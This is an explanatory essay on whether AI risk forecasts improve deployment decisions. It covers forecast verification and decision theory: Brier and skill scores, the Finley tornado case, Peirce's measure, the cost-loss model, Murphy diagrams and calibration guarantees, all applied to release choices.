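# Do AI risk forecasts improve deployment decisions? Measuring forecasts against baseline policies

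## What does it mean to judge a forecast by the decisions it leads to?

An AI risk forecast is an estimate, usually a probability, of how likely an AI system is to cause some harm or how often it will misbehave. Developers, governments and outside researchers make these forecasts partly to help decide whether and how to release new systems. One way to judge the forecasts is to compare them with what later happened, as weather services have long done. Another is to ask whether people made better decisions with the forecasts than they would have made without them. The two methods often give the same answer, but they can give different ones, and most of the theory of how the answers differ comes from meteorology, statistics and decision theory.

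Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can operate a user's computer. Its forecasting team puts the probability of a serious security incident in the first six months at 2%. The developer releases the model with two safeguards it had planned before the forecast, a filter that blocks suspicious commands and a restriction to approved websites. It would have kept both if the forecast had been 0.5% or 10%, because they were cheap and customers expected them. Even if the forecast was excellent, it had no decision value, because the developer would have done the same thing without it.

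Decision value here means how much acting on the forecast lowers expected expense compared with following a fixed rule. Expected expense is the average total of spending on protection and harm suffered anyway. Because it is an average, forecasting can have value even when a particular forecast leaves the plan unchanged. If the team might have come back with 40%, and the developer would then have delayed the release, the forecasting had value even when the answer was 2%. The value in the example is zero because no number the team was at all likely to produce would have changed the plan.

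The meteorologist Allan Murphy gave the distinction its standard form. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three kinds of goodness:

- consistency, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement
- quality, the match between forecasts and what actually happened
- value, the benefit that decision makers get from using the forecasts

If a forecaster privately thinks the risk is 10% but writes 2% because nobody wants to move the launch date, the forecast is inconsistent whether or not any harm follows. Outsiders can rarely detect this. Brooks and Doswell (1996) compared forecasts with observations and wrote that they could say nothing about consistency.

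A forecast's quality is easy to confuse with its value. *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group of the World Meteorological Organization, gives a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as an example of high quality with little value. In its example of the reverse, a detailed weather model correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. Most standard scores would rate that forecast as poor, yet it could be very useful to someone writing the public forecast for the region.

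Sometimes a forecast matters little even when the stakes are high, because people can do little in response. Doswell and Brooks, in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, give the example of a farmer whose crop could be destroyed by hail. Warnings of severe thunderstorms generally come less than an hour ahead, and in that time the farmer can do very little to save the crop. The farmer does have to decide whether to buy hail insurance, but that decision depends on how often hail falls in the area, and hardly at all on how accurate hailstorm forecasts are. *Predictability past predictability present* notes that the value of weather forecasts in general depends on people's ability to take some mitigating action, as well as on the information in the forecasts.

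### Scoring a probability forecast

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a precisely defined event that will either happen or not. When the US Weather Bureau made probabilities of precipitation an official nationwide product in 1965, the event was at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at a specific measuring point within a stated period. Wilks recounts in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* that members of the public and some forecasters still misunderstood the numbers, for instance by taking them to cover a whole area. "A 2% chance of harm" is much vaguer until someone specifies which harm, over how many months, and with which safeguards in place.

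It is hard to check one such forecast alone. If an incident follows a 2% forecast, the forecaster may have been wrong or merely unlucky. Evaluators therefore collect many forecasts and look at their calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. They take all the occasions on which the forecaster gave 20%, say, and see whether the event followed about one time in five. (Meteorologists usually call this reliability.)

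That kind of trust requires data. According to Wilks, before the meteorologist Ed Epstein had seen any results for the new rain probabilities he studied in the 1960s, he thought a forecast of 50% meant the true chance could easily be anywhere from 20% to 80%. By 1980, half a year of forecasts across the United States gave evaluators around 12,000 cases to check. With samples that large, and observed frequencies close to the stated probabilities, users could take the forecasts at face value.

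Calibration is also a fairly weak requirement. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to distinguish occasions when an event is likely from those when it isn't.

The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

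$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the forecast probability for case $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Say a team forecasts harm from four releases at 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%, and only the last release causes any. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.16, which add up to 0.22, so the Brier score is 0.22 / 4 = 0.055. A team that had answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

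The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. To see why, take a forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ and reports $x$. The expected score is

$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = (x-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster can't change the last term, and $(x-p)^2$ is smallest when $x = p$. Not every sensible-looking score works this way. If evaluators used the distance between probability and outcome without squaring it, the expected score would be $p + x(1-2p)$, and for any $p$ below one half the best report would be zero. Paying AI risk forecasters by that score would reward them for calling every unlikely harm impossible. A proper rule removes this conflict between Murphy's consistency and a good score for quality, but forecasters who care more about the launch date than the score can still report a probability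 they don't believe.

A forecaster can also get a low Brier score without knowing anything about any release. If one release in a thousand causes a particular harm, a forecaster who always writes 0% will score about 0.001, which looks nearly perfect. *Forecast verification* makes the general point that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without real skill.

### Reference forecasts and baseline policies

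The usual remedy is to compare the forecast with a reference forecast, a simple prediction that takes no special insight. Meteorologists mostly use climatology, meaning the long-run average, or persistence, meaning no change from the latest observation. The corresponding choices for an AI system might be the historical rate of harm or the rate for the developer's previous model. Forecast skill is how much more accurate a forecast is than its reference, by a stated score. A skill score turns this into a share of the improvement that a perfect forecast would bring:

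$$\text{skill score} = \frac{S - S_r}{S_p - S_r}$$

Here $S$ is the score of the forecast, $S_r$ that of the reference and $S_p$ that of a perfect forecast. A perfect Brier score is 0, so for that score the formula reduces to $1 - S/S_r$. Suppose one in four earlier releases had caused harm. A reference forecast of 25% for each of the four new releases would score 0.1875, and the team's skill would be 1 − 0.055 / 0.1875, or about 0.71. Against a reference of 50% every time, the same four forecasts would have a skill of 0.78. A skill figure therefore means little unless the score and the reference come with it. Zero means no improvement, and a negative figure means that the reference did better. (Four cases are far too few for a real evaluation. Skill scores are unstable in small samples, and rare events need larger ones.)

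"Baseline" can also mean what the decision maker would do without the forecast, such as "always release" or "always restrict access first". A baseline policy of this kind has an expected loss, but evaluators can't give it a Brier score, as they can a reference forecast, because it contains no probability.

Wilks uses decision analysis to measure the value of forecasts against a default action. The default is the action that would be best if one had only a naive forecast, such as the long-run average. For each forecast that might arrive, one then finds the best action and its expected outcome, and averages those outcomes according to how often each forecast comes up. The value of the forecasts is this average minus the expected outcome of the default. Wilks quotes Murphy (1994): "Weather forecasts possess no intrinsic value in an economic sense." In this calculation, forecasts can have positive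 value only if at least some of them lead to an action other than the default.

Some invented numbers show how a forecast can beat its reference and still be no improvement on the policy. Say that 30% of a developer's past releases led to minor incidents. A new forecasting team can tell the releases with a 10% chance of an incident from those with a 50% chance, and half of the releases fall in each group. Its expected Brier score is 0.17, against 0.21 for a constant forecast of 30%, so its skill is about 0.19. But restricting access is cheap enough for this developer to be worth doing whenever the probability is above 5%. It restricts every release with the forecasts, and it would have restricted every release without them. If restriction were dearer, and paid for itself only above 20%, the developer could use the same forecasts to release half of its models openly, and they would have value.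 (The cost-loss model, the simplest formal version of this reasoning, has just two actions and two outcomes.)

In Wilks's scheme the default action follows from the reference forecast, but inside a company it may not. A company might habitually release to selected customers first because of a contract, a law or a past scare, and that habit could be much better or worse than the best response to the historical rate. An evaluator therefore has to find out what the company's habit is. Doswell and Brooks found a similar difficulty with weather services. Calculating the value of forecasts requires knowing what users' costs and losses would have been without them, which is often difficult to document.

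### Release decisions and AI risk forecasts

A deployment decision is the choice of what to do with an AI system that its developer could release. The main options are to:

- release it generally
- restrict it, for example to employees or to organisations that the developer has vetted
- add safeguards, such as output filters or monitoring of how people use it
- delay the release while testing or further training continues
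- withhold it

Developers combine these options, and they decide more than once about the same model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a sequence in which a model starts in sandboxed research, moves to practical work by employees, and then becomes available outside the company, with a safety review before each move. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A forecast could affect any of these decisions, and it might change whether the public can use a model without changing whether employees can.

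Developers already have rules for some of these choices. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The rule takes effect based on what the model can do, without using a probability of harm. A harm forecast could still affect the outcome later, when people judge whether the remaining risk is low enough.

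The AI risk forecasts that might inform such decisions predict very different things. Some predict how often a model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, for example, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had unreleased OpenAI models write new replies within old user conversations and counted the bad ones. Other forecasts use risk models to estimate harm. These models break a danger such as a cyberattack into steps, put a number on each step, and combine the numbers into an expected amount of damage. Still others give the probability of a catastrophe, such as an expert's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century.

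## How can a less accurate forecast be worth more?

In July 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts. More than 96% were correct, but critics soon pointed out that he would have been right more often if he had never forecast a tornado. The dispute produced an early version of the calculation that meteorologists now use to value forecasts.

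Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, describes the experiment. From March to May, Finley covered 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he declared conditions in each district favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for a period of eight hours, and he treated these statements as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado". A tornado forecast counted as correct only if at least one funnel cloud passed clearly within the district during the period. The pooled results look like this:

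| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley judged his forecasts by the percentage that were correct, which was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%, without studying the weather. Gilbert called it a "serious fallacy" to treat tornadoes and their absence as equally hard to forecast when tornadoes are rare. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, quote a letter to *Science* from that August, signed only "G.", whose writer attributes this strategy to "an ignoramus in tornado studies".

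Finley's tornado forecasts were still much better than chance. A tornado followed 28% of them, compared with 1.8% of all occasions. Ebert and Milne calculate that he had about 15 times as many hits as he would have expected from issuing the same number of tornado forecasts at random. The ignoramus, who never forecast a tornado, would have missed all 51.

### Peirce's two measures

The logician C. S. Peirce responded in November with *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, a paper in *Science*. He imagined an infallible forecaster making a fraction $i$ of the predictions and someone who knows nothing making the rest at random. A real forecaster's success is the value of $i$ that would produce the same results.

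To find it, suppose the random forecaster says "tornado" a fraction $q$ of the time. The hit rate $H$, meaning the share of tornadoes that the pair forecast, is $i + (1-i)q$. The false alarm rate $F$, meaning the share of tornado-free occasions on which they forecast one, is $(1-i)q$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

$$i = H - F.$$

For Finley this is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or about 0.52. Someone who always says "no tornado" has no hits and no false alarms, and scores zero. (The false alarm rate is only 2.6% here because tornado-free occasions were so common. It is easy to confuse with the share of tornado forecasts that turned out to be false alarms, which was 72%.)

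Peirce also proposed a formula for the average profit per prediction, which Murphy thinks was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of the value of weather forecasts. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) gives the formula as the proportion of hits times the profit from each, minus the proportion of false alarms times the loss from each. Finley's 28 hits and 72 false alarms give a positive total if a hit gains more than 72/28, or about 2.6, times what a false alarm loses. The ignoramus never issues a warning, so he earns nothing. Anyone who would accept three false alarms for one correct tornado warning should therefore have preferred Finley, despite his lower percentage of correct forecasts.

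Peirce's formula compares forecasts with doing nothing. In 1890 another writer, Nichols, saw that this was not always the right comparison, because people also judged the weather from experience and popular signs. According to Murphy, Nichols compared what users gained or lost by following the official forecasts with what they would have gained or lost by relying on those methods. He also observed that a probability too low to justify a rain forecast might justify a tornado warning, because much more was at stake.

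### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists usually put these ideas together in the cost-loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to the early twentieth century. A decision maker faces a harmful event that will either happen or not, and can either protect against it or do nothing. Protection costs $C$ whatever happens. If the event comes and the decision maker has done nothing, the loss is $L$. Take a council deciding whether to grit a road before a cold night:

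| | Ice forms | No ice forms |
|---|---|---|
| Grit the road | $C$ | $C$ |
| Do nothing | $L$ | 0 |

If the probability of ice is $p$, doing nothing has an expected expense of $pL$, because the council loses $L$ on a fraction $p$ of such nights and nothing on the others. Gritting has an expense of $C$ every time. The council should therefore grit when $pL$ is greater than $C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

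The cost-loss ratio $C/L$ is the decision threshold. If gritting costs $2,000 and untreated ice costs $40,000 in accidents and delays, the ratio is 0.05 and the council should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 5%. If a developer's cost of restricting a model and its loss from leaving the model unrestricted are both a thousand times larger, the ratio is still 0.05, and the developer should restrict the model whenever the risk is above 5%. The rule depends on the forecasts being calibrated. If ice forms on only 2% of the nights for which the forecaster says 6%, the council will waste money by gritting on those nights.

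Valuing a set of forecasts means comparing the average expense of four ways of deciding. Let $s$ be the base rate, the fraction of occasions on which the event happens.

- Never protecting costs $sL$ per occasion.
- Always protecting costs $C$.
- Following the forecasts costs $C$ for every hit and every false alarm, and $L$ for every miss.
- Acting on perfect forecasts costs $sC$, because one protects only when the event is coming.

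As in Wilks's scheme, the baseline policy is to always protect when $C/L$ is below the base rate and never protect when it is above, because that is the cheaper choice given only the base rate.

Over the 2,803 occasions in Finley's table, never protecting would have cost $51L$ and always protecting $2{,}803C$. Following Finley's forecasts would have cost $100C + 23L$, for protection on the 100 occasions when he forecast a tornado and full losses from the 23 tornadoes he missed. Following perfect forecasts would have cost $51C$.

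Following Finley's forecasts is cheaper than never protecting if $100C + 23L < 51L$, which simplifies to $C/L < 0.28$. It is cheaper than always protecting if $100C + 23L < 2{,}803C$, or $C/L > 23/2{,}703$, which is about 0.0085. Between those two ratios, following his forecasts costs less than either fixed policy.

The limits follow from the threshold rule. Someone whose ratio is above 0.28 should not protect even when Finley forecasts a tornado, because a tornado followed 28% of those forecasts. Someone whose ratio is below 0.0085 should protect even when he forecasts no tornado, because a tornado followed 0.85% of those forecasts. Finley's forecasts have no decision value for either person. Brooks (2020) gives the event's observed frequencies after a "no" and after a "yes" as the limits for yes-or-no forecasts in general.

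Suppose that protecting a district costs $5,000 and a tornado in an unprotected district costs $100,000. Over the three months, always protecting would have cost $14.0 million, never protecting $5.1 million, and following Finley $2.8 million. Following the ignoramus, who had a higher percentage of correct forecasts, would have cost people $2.3 million more than following Finley.

The percentage of correct forecasts gives the wrong ranking here because it counts every error equally. Compared with perfect foresight, a false alarm wastes $C$, and a miss wastes $L - C$, the loss minus the cost of the protection that would have prevented it. These amounts are equal only when $C$ is half of $L$, and in that case Finley's 95 errors are worse than the ignoramus's 51. When $C$ is 5% of $L$, a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so 72 false alarms are worth accepting to avoid 28 misses.

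Medical researchers use a very similar method, called decision curve analysis, to judge models that predict disease. They compare treating the patients a model flags with treating everyone and with treating no one. Rousson and Zumbrunn applied this to records of 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. A model that used only cholesterol beat both fixed policies when the level of risk at which a doctor would treat was between roughly 15% and 35%. Adding five more variables, including age and blood pressure, raised the upper limit to about 50%. The better model was useful to more doctors, but a doctor who would treat at a risk of 10% gained almost nothing from either model.

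### Relative value

A saving of $2.3 million is hard to interpret without knowing how much anyone could have saved. Relative value is the saving that a forecast achieves over the baseline policy, as a share of the saving that a perfect forecast would achieve:

$$V = \frac{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

Each $E$ is an average expense. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, credits the measure to Richardson (2000) and Wilks (2001). The measure is also called relative economic value, and *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) calls it the value score. A perfect forecast has a relative value of 1. A value of 0 means the forecast saves nothing over the baseline policy, and a negative value means the user would have done better to ignore the forecast.

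In the invented example, perfect forecasts would have cost $0.255 million. The relative value of Finley's forecasts is (5.1 − 2.8) / (5.1 − 0.255), or about 0.47. Dividing every expense by $L$ shows that only the ratio $C/L$ matters, so we can calculate the same forecasts' relative value for any user. The expenses below are totals for all 2,803 occasions, in multiples of $L$.

| $C/L$ | Baseline policy | Baseline expense | Following Finley | Perfect forecasts | Relative value |
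|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | always protect | 14.0 | 23.5 | 0.3 | −0.69 |
| 0.01 | always protect | 28.0 | 24.0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.018 | either | 51.0 | 24.8 | 0.9 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | never protect | 51.0 | 28.0 | 2.6 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | never protect | 51.0 | 33.0 | 5.1 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | never protect | 51.0 | 43.0 | 10.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | never protect | 51.0 | 73.0 | 25.5 | −0.86 |

Plotted against $C/L$, relative value rises steeply from below zero to a peak and then falls away more gently. For Finley the two sides of the curve are

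$$V = \frac{2{,}703\,\alpha - 23}{2{,}752\,\alpha} \quad \text{and} \quad V = \frac{28 - 100\,\alpha}{51\,(1 - \alpha)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the cost-loss ratio. The left-hand formula applies when $\alpha$ is below the base rate of 0.018, and it increases with $\alpha$. The right-hand formula applies above the base rate, and it decreases.

The peak comes where $C/L$ equals the base rate $s$, and its height is $H - F$. At that ratio $C = sL$, so never protecting and always protecting cost the same. Compared with never protecting, each hit saves $L - C$, or $(1-s)L$, and each false alarm wastes $C$, or $sL$. Hits make up a fraction $sH$ of all occasions and false alarms a fraction $(1-s)F$, so the average net saving per occasion is $s(1-s)L(H-F)$. A perfect forecast has $H = 1$ and $F = 0$, so it saves $s(1-s)L$, and the ratio of the two savings is $H - F$. This ratio is Peirce's first measure,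 so his 0.52 for Finley is the largest share of the possible saving that any user could have had from the forecasts.

Richardson, in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, explains that a forecast's value peaks when the two fixed policies are equally good, because knowing the base rate then does not help a user choose between them. If protection is very cheap or very expensive relative to the loss, one of the fixed policies is already close to ideal, and a few mistaken forecasts can cost more than the rest save. Richardson examined four sets of real forecasts of European temperatures six days ahead. All four had substantial skill, but none was useful to anyone with a cost-loss ratio above about 0.6.

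Peirce's measure is therefore a good guide to a forecast's value for only some users. Ebert and Milne argue that it is the only adequate skill score in the literature for rare and severe events, partly because it penalises a miss more than a false alarm. In Finley's case, one more miss would lower the score by 1/51 and one more false alarm by 1/2,752, so a miss counts 54 times as much. But that weight comes entirely from the rarity of tornadoes. Someone with a ratio of 0.2 regards a miss as only four times as bad as a false alarm, and could reasonably prefer a forecaster with a lower score who raised fewer false alarms.

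Finley's yes-or-no forecasts also gave every user the same threshold for acting. Probability forecasts let users choose thresholds that suit their own costs, so a wider range of users benefits. In Richardson's temperature example, a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 could get 40% of the value of a perfect forecast by acting whenever the probability was at least 10%. If that user had waited for the probability to exceed 50%, the forecasts would have had no value to them.

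Researchers still use relative value, for example in *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026) for forecasts of disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and in *MW-Nowcast* (2026) for heavy rain up to six hours ahead. *MW-Nowcast* tries every available threshold for each cost-loss ratio and reports the best result. This probably somewhat overstates what users would gain in practice, because they wouldn't know the best threshold in advance. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) used a stricter test. It calibrated probabilities on results from February 1999 and then measured the value of forecasts for April to June, since real users would also have had to rely on past results.

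### Assumptions of the model

The basic model assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. Zhu and colleagues instead divide the loss into preventable and unpreventable parts. The unpreventable part adds the same amount to the expense of every policy, so it cancels out of relative value. The relevant ratio is therefore the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. If a precaution costs 0.2 times the total loss but prevents only half of that loss, the ratio is 0.4, and Finley's forecasts, which would be useful at 0.2, are useless.

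Users also need to know their costs and losses, and Richardson warns that they often don't. He collected published estimates of $C/L$, including 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel to load on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A rough figure is sometimes enough. The upper end of Finley's useful range is about 33 times the lower end, so someone who knew only that their ratio was a few per cent could safely have followed his forecasts.

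If a tornado warning causes panic, that harm belongs in $C$, and a large enough harm would push the ratio above 0.28. Fear of mass panic was one reason the Signal Service banned the word "tornado" from official forecasts while Finley was still developing his methods, according to NOAA's *Our Stories*. The calculation also makes sense only for someone who bears the costs and losses of a whole district. A tornado threatened only a few of the farms in a district, so for any one farmer the chance of damage after a tornado forecast was far below 28%. Some losses are also hard to express in money, such as loss of life, an example Zhu and colleagues give.

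Decision makers often have more than two actions to choose from. AI developers, for example, may be able to restrict, delay or withhold a model. *Beyond skill scores* (2020), a study of month-ahead energy forecasts in France, suggests that the cost-loss model can miss a forecast's benefits in such cases. Some of the longer-range forecasts saved money in simulations of more realistic decisions, even though the cost-loss model had valued them at zero.

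The model also ranks policies by their average expense, which matters most to someone who will face the same choice many times and can absorb the bad results. Even Finley's 2,803 occasions included only 100 tornado forecasts. If each was an independent trial, the upper limit of 0.28 could have fallen anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.37 by chance. An AI developer has far fewer releases from which to estimate such a limit, and if a harm can happen only once, there is no series of outcomes to average.

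## When does higher skill guarantee better decisions?

Suppose 10 of 1,000 AI model releases, including minor updates, cause serious harm. Forecaster A gives an 8% chance of harm to 100 releases, eight of which are harmful, and 0.22% to the other 900, two of which are harmful. Forecaster B gives 75% to eight releases, six of which are harmful, and 0.40% to the other 992, four of which are harmful. Both forecasters are calibrated, apart from rounding. Against a reference forecast of 1% for every release, A has a Brier skill of 5.5% and B has 44.6%.

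The developer loses $L = 100$ from each harmful release unless it restricts that release, which costs $C$. If $C$ is 1, its decision threshold is $C/L = 1\%$. With A's forecasts, it spends 100 on restricting 100 releases and loses 200 from the two harmful ones it misses, for a total of 300. With B's, it spends 8 and loses 400, for a total of 408. If $C$ is 20, the threshold rises to 20%. None of A's forecasts reach it, so the developer restricts nothing, as it would have done without A. B's forecasts reduce its total expense to 560.

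| | Brier skill | Total expense if $C = 1$ | Total expense if $C = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never restrict | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always restrict | – | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Follow A | 5.5% | 300 | 1,000 |
| Follow B | 44.6% | 408 | 560 |
| Follow perfect forecasts | 100% | 10 | 200 |

B has eight times A's skill, but a developer that loses little from each restriction would lose 36% more overall by following B. A's high-risk group has 92 more releases than B's, including two more harmful ones. Restricting the larger group is worthwhile if the developer loses less from the 92 extra restrictions than the 200 it would lose from those two harmful releases, so the loss per restriction, $C$, must be below about 2.2.

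### Scores as averages over decision makers

A developer could score forecasts by its own losses. For each release, it would find the action that would be best if the forecast were right, then score the forecaster by the loss that action actually produced. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) prove in *U-Calibration* that this procedure turns any decision problem into a proper scoring rule. If a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ and reports $q$, the developer chooses the action with the lowest expected loss at $q$. Any other report leads to an action whose expected loss at $q$ is at least as high, so the forecaster can't expect to gain by misreporting.

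Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that, conversely, every proper scoring rule gives the losses of some decision problem in which the action is choosing a number to report. They call the equivalence well known and cite Leonard Savage's 1971 work.

A score based on one decision ignores many differences between forecasts. With a threshold of 20%, forecasts of 25% and 95% get the same score, because both lead the developer to restrict the release. The Brier score distinguishes them because it combines many thresholds.

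To see how, write $\alpha$ for a user's cost-loss ratio and count only the expense beyond what perfect foresight would have cost, in multiples of $L$. A false alarm then costs $\alpha$ and a miss costs $1-\alpha$:

$$S_\alpha(p,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } y = 0 \text{ and } p > \alpha \\ 1-\alpha & \text{if } y = 1 \text{ and } p \le \alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Now average this over users whose ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If no harm follows a forecast of $p$, only the users with ratios below $p$ have protected needlessly. If harm does follow, only those with ratios of $p$ or more have been caught out. The two averages are

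$$\int_0^p \alpha\,d\alpha = \frac{p^2}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \int_p^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2}.$$

In a population where everyone stands to lose the same amount $L$ and every cost-loss ratio is equally common, the average excess expense from a forecast is half its squared error, in units of $L$, whether or not the event occurs. The Brier score is therefore twice this expense averaged over all forecasts.

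Few real populations look like that. For half of these imaginary users, protection would have to cost more than half of what it saves. The published ratios in the previous section run from 0.01 to 0.125, and less than an eighth of the imaginary users fall in that range. B has the better Brier score because it is more useful to most of the imaginary users, and the developer with $C = 1$ belongs to a small minority.

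Other proper scores use different weights. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, weights each ratio by $1/(\alpha(1-\alpha))$, so it emphasizes ratios near 0 and 1 much more. By that score, A's skill is about 25% and B's is about 45%, so B still comes first but by much less. Accuracy, the percentage of correct yes-or-no forecasts, puts all its weight on a ratio of 0.5.

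*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) credits Mark Schervish with recognising in 1989 that proper scores are averages over two-action decisions with different cost ratios. Machine-learning researchers rarely use this result. Flores and colleagues had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, and fewer than 15% of papers used a proper score.

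### Murphy diagrams

An evaluator can show the result for each cost-loss ratio instead of averaging over them. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, recommend plotting a forecaster's average excess expense against the ratio. They call the plot a Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy, who drew similar ones in the 1970s. The area under the curve is half the Brier score.

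The curves for A and B cross at a ratio of about 0.022. A's curve is lower from about 0.002 to that point, and B's is lower from there up to 0.75. Outside this range, both sets of forecasts lead to the same fixed policy. At a ratio of 0.01, the excess expense over all 1,000 releases is 2.9 times $L$ with A's forecasts and 4.0 times $L$ with B's. At a ratio of 0.2, it is 8.0 times $L$ with A's and 3.6 times $L$ with B's. The area between the curves where B's is lower is more than 120 times the area where A's is lower, so the Brier score heavily favours B.

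If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, no user does better with the second forecaster. Ehm and colleagues say that the first forecaster dominates the second. The dominant forecaster also does at least as well under every proper score, because each proper score is a weighted average of points on the curve. This covers users with more than two possible actions, because their losses form a proper score too. When one forecaster dominates the other, the one with higher skill is therefore at least as good for every user.

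Dominance is a demanding standard. In simulated data for 10 forecasters and 21 events, Ehm and colleagues found it in only three of the 45 possible pairs of forecasters. They also found it in real data when they compared two sources of current-quarter recession forecasts, a survey of professional forecasters in the United States and a statistical model based on interest rates. Over 186 quarters, the survey's curve was lower at every ratio, although the difference was statistically clear only when the ratio was small.

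### Blackwell's condition

One can sometimes tell that a forecast is better for everyone without calculating any losses. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision maker exactly when adding noise unrelated to the outcome to the first could produce the second. Anyone with the better source could add the noise themselves and then act as they would have with the worse one, so the better source can't leave them worse off. Blackwell also proved the converse, which is harder to show. If no such noise would turn the first source into the second, some decision maker is better off with the second.

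Adding noise to A's forecasts would mix the releases in its two groups. A mixture's rate of harm always lies between the rates of its component groups, so nobody could use A's forecasts, which go no higher than 8%, to pick out a group with a 75% rate. Nobody could use B's forecasts, which go no lower than 0.40%, to pick out a group with a 0.22% rate either, so neither forecaster is better for everyone.

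A developer with both sets of forecasts could do at least as well as with either set alone. Suppose that B's eight high-risk releases are all among A's 100. The combined forecasts are then 75% for those eight releases, about 2.2% for the other 92 on A's list and 0.22% for the rest. The developer's expense is 300 if $C$ is 1 and 560 if $C$ is 20, which in each case matches the better result from A or B alone. Adding A's forecasts to B's raises the Brier skill only from 44.6% to 44.9%, but it cuts the developer's expense by about a quarter if $C$ is 1.

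Ehm and colleagues report a related theorem that Holzmann and Eulert proved in 2014. If two forecasters both make ideal use of what they know, and one knows everything the other knows, the better-informed forecaster dominates. Ehm and colleagues point out that forecasts are hardly ever ideal in practice, and each forecaster may know things the other doesn't.

### What calibration guarantees

In the table, neither forecaster costs the developer more than the cheaper of the two fixed policies. Calibration guarantees this. To prove it, let $w_p$ be the share of occasions on which the forecast is $p$, and let

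$$e(a,p) = p \cdot \text{cost}(a, \text{harm}) + (1-p) \cdot \text{cost}(a, \text{no harm})$$

be the expected expense of taking action $a$ when the probability is $p$. If the forecasts are calibrated, harm does follow a fraction $p$ of the forecasts of $p$, so $e(a,p)$ is also the average expense that the action really leads to on those occasions. Someone who acts on the forecasts takes the cheapest action for each value of $p$. Someone with a fixed policy takes one action throughout. Hence

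$$\sum_p w_p \min_a e(a,p) \;\le\; \min_a \sum_p w_p\, e(a,p).$$

The left side is the expected loss from following the forecasts, and the right side is the expected loss from the best fixed action. The inequality holds because the forecast user can choose the fixed action at every value of $p$, and chooses another only when doing so lowers the expected loss.

The proof works for any number of actions. With two actions, the forecasts save money only within a range of thresholds, as in Finley's case. The range is 0.22% to 8% for A and 0.40% to 75% for B.

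The guarantee holds only if the forecasts stay calibrated on future releases, and it covers only comparisons with fixed actions. A developer that already restricts some models based on its own tests isn't following a fixed action, so it could end up worse off if it replaced those tests with calibrated forecasts that ignored the test results.

Positive skill doesn't guarantee better decisions. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, half of all events happen, and a forecaster who always says either 0% or 100% is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. A user must bet on whether each event will happen. A bet that it will happen wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet that it won't wins 0.1 or loses 0.9, so betting that it will happen is better whenever its probability is above 10%. A user who relies on the constant forecast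 therefore always bets that the event will happen and earns 0.4 per event on average, while a user who follows the forecaster earns 0.3.

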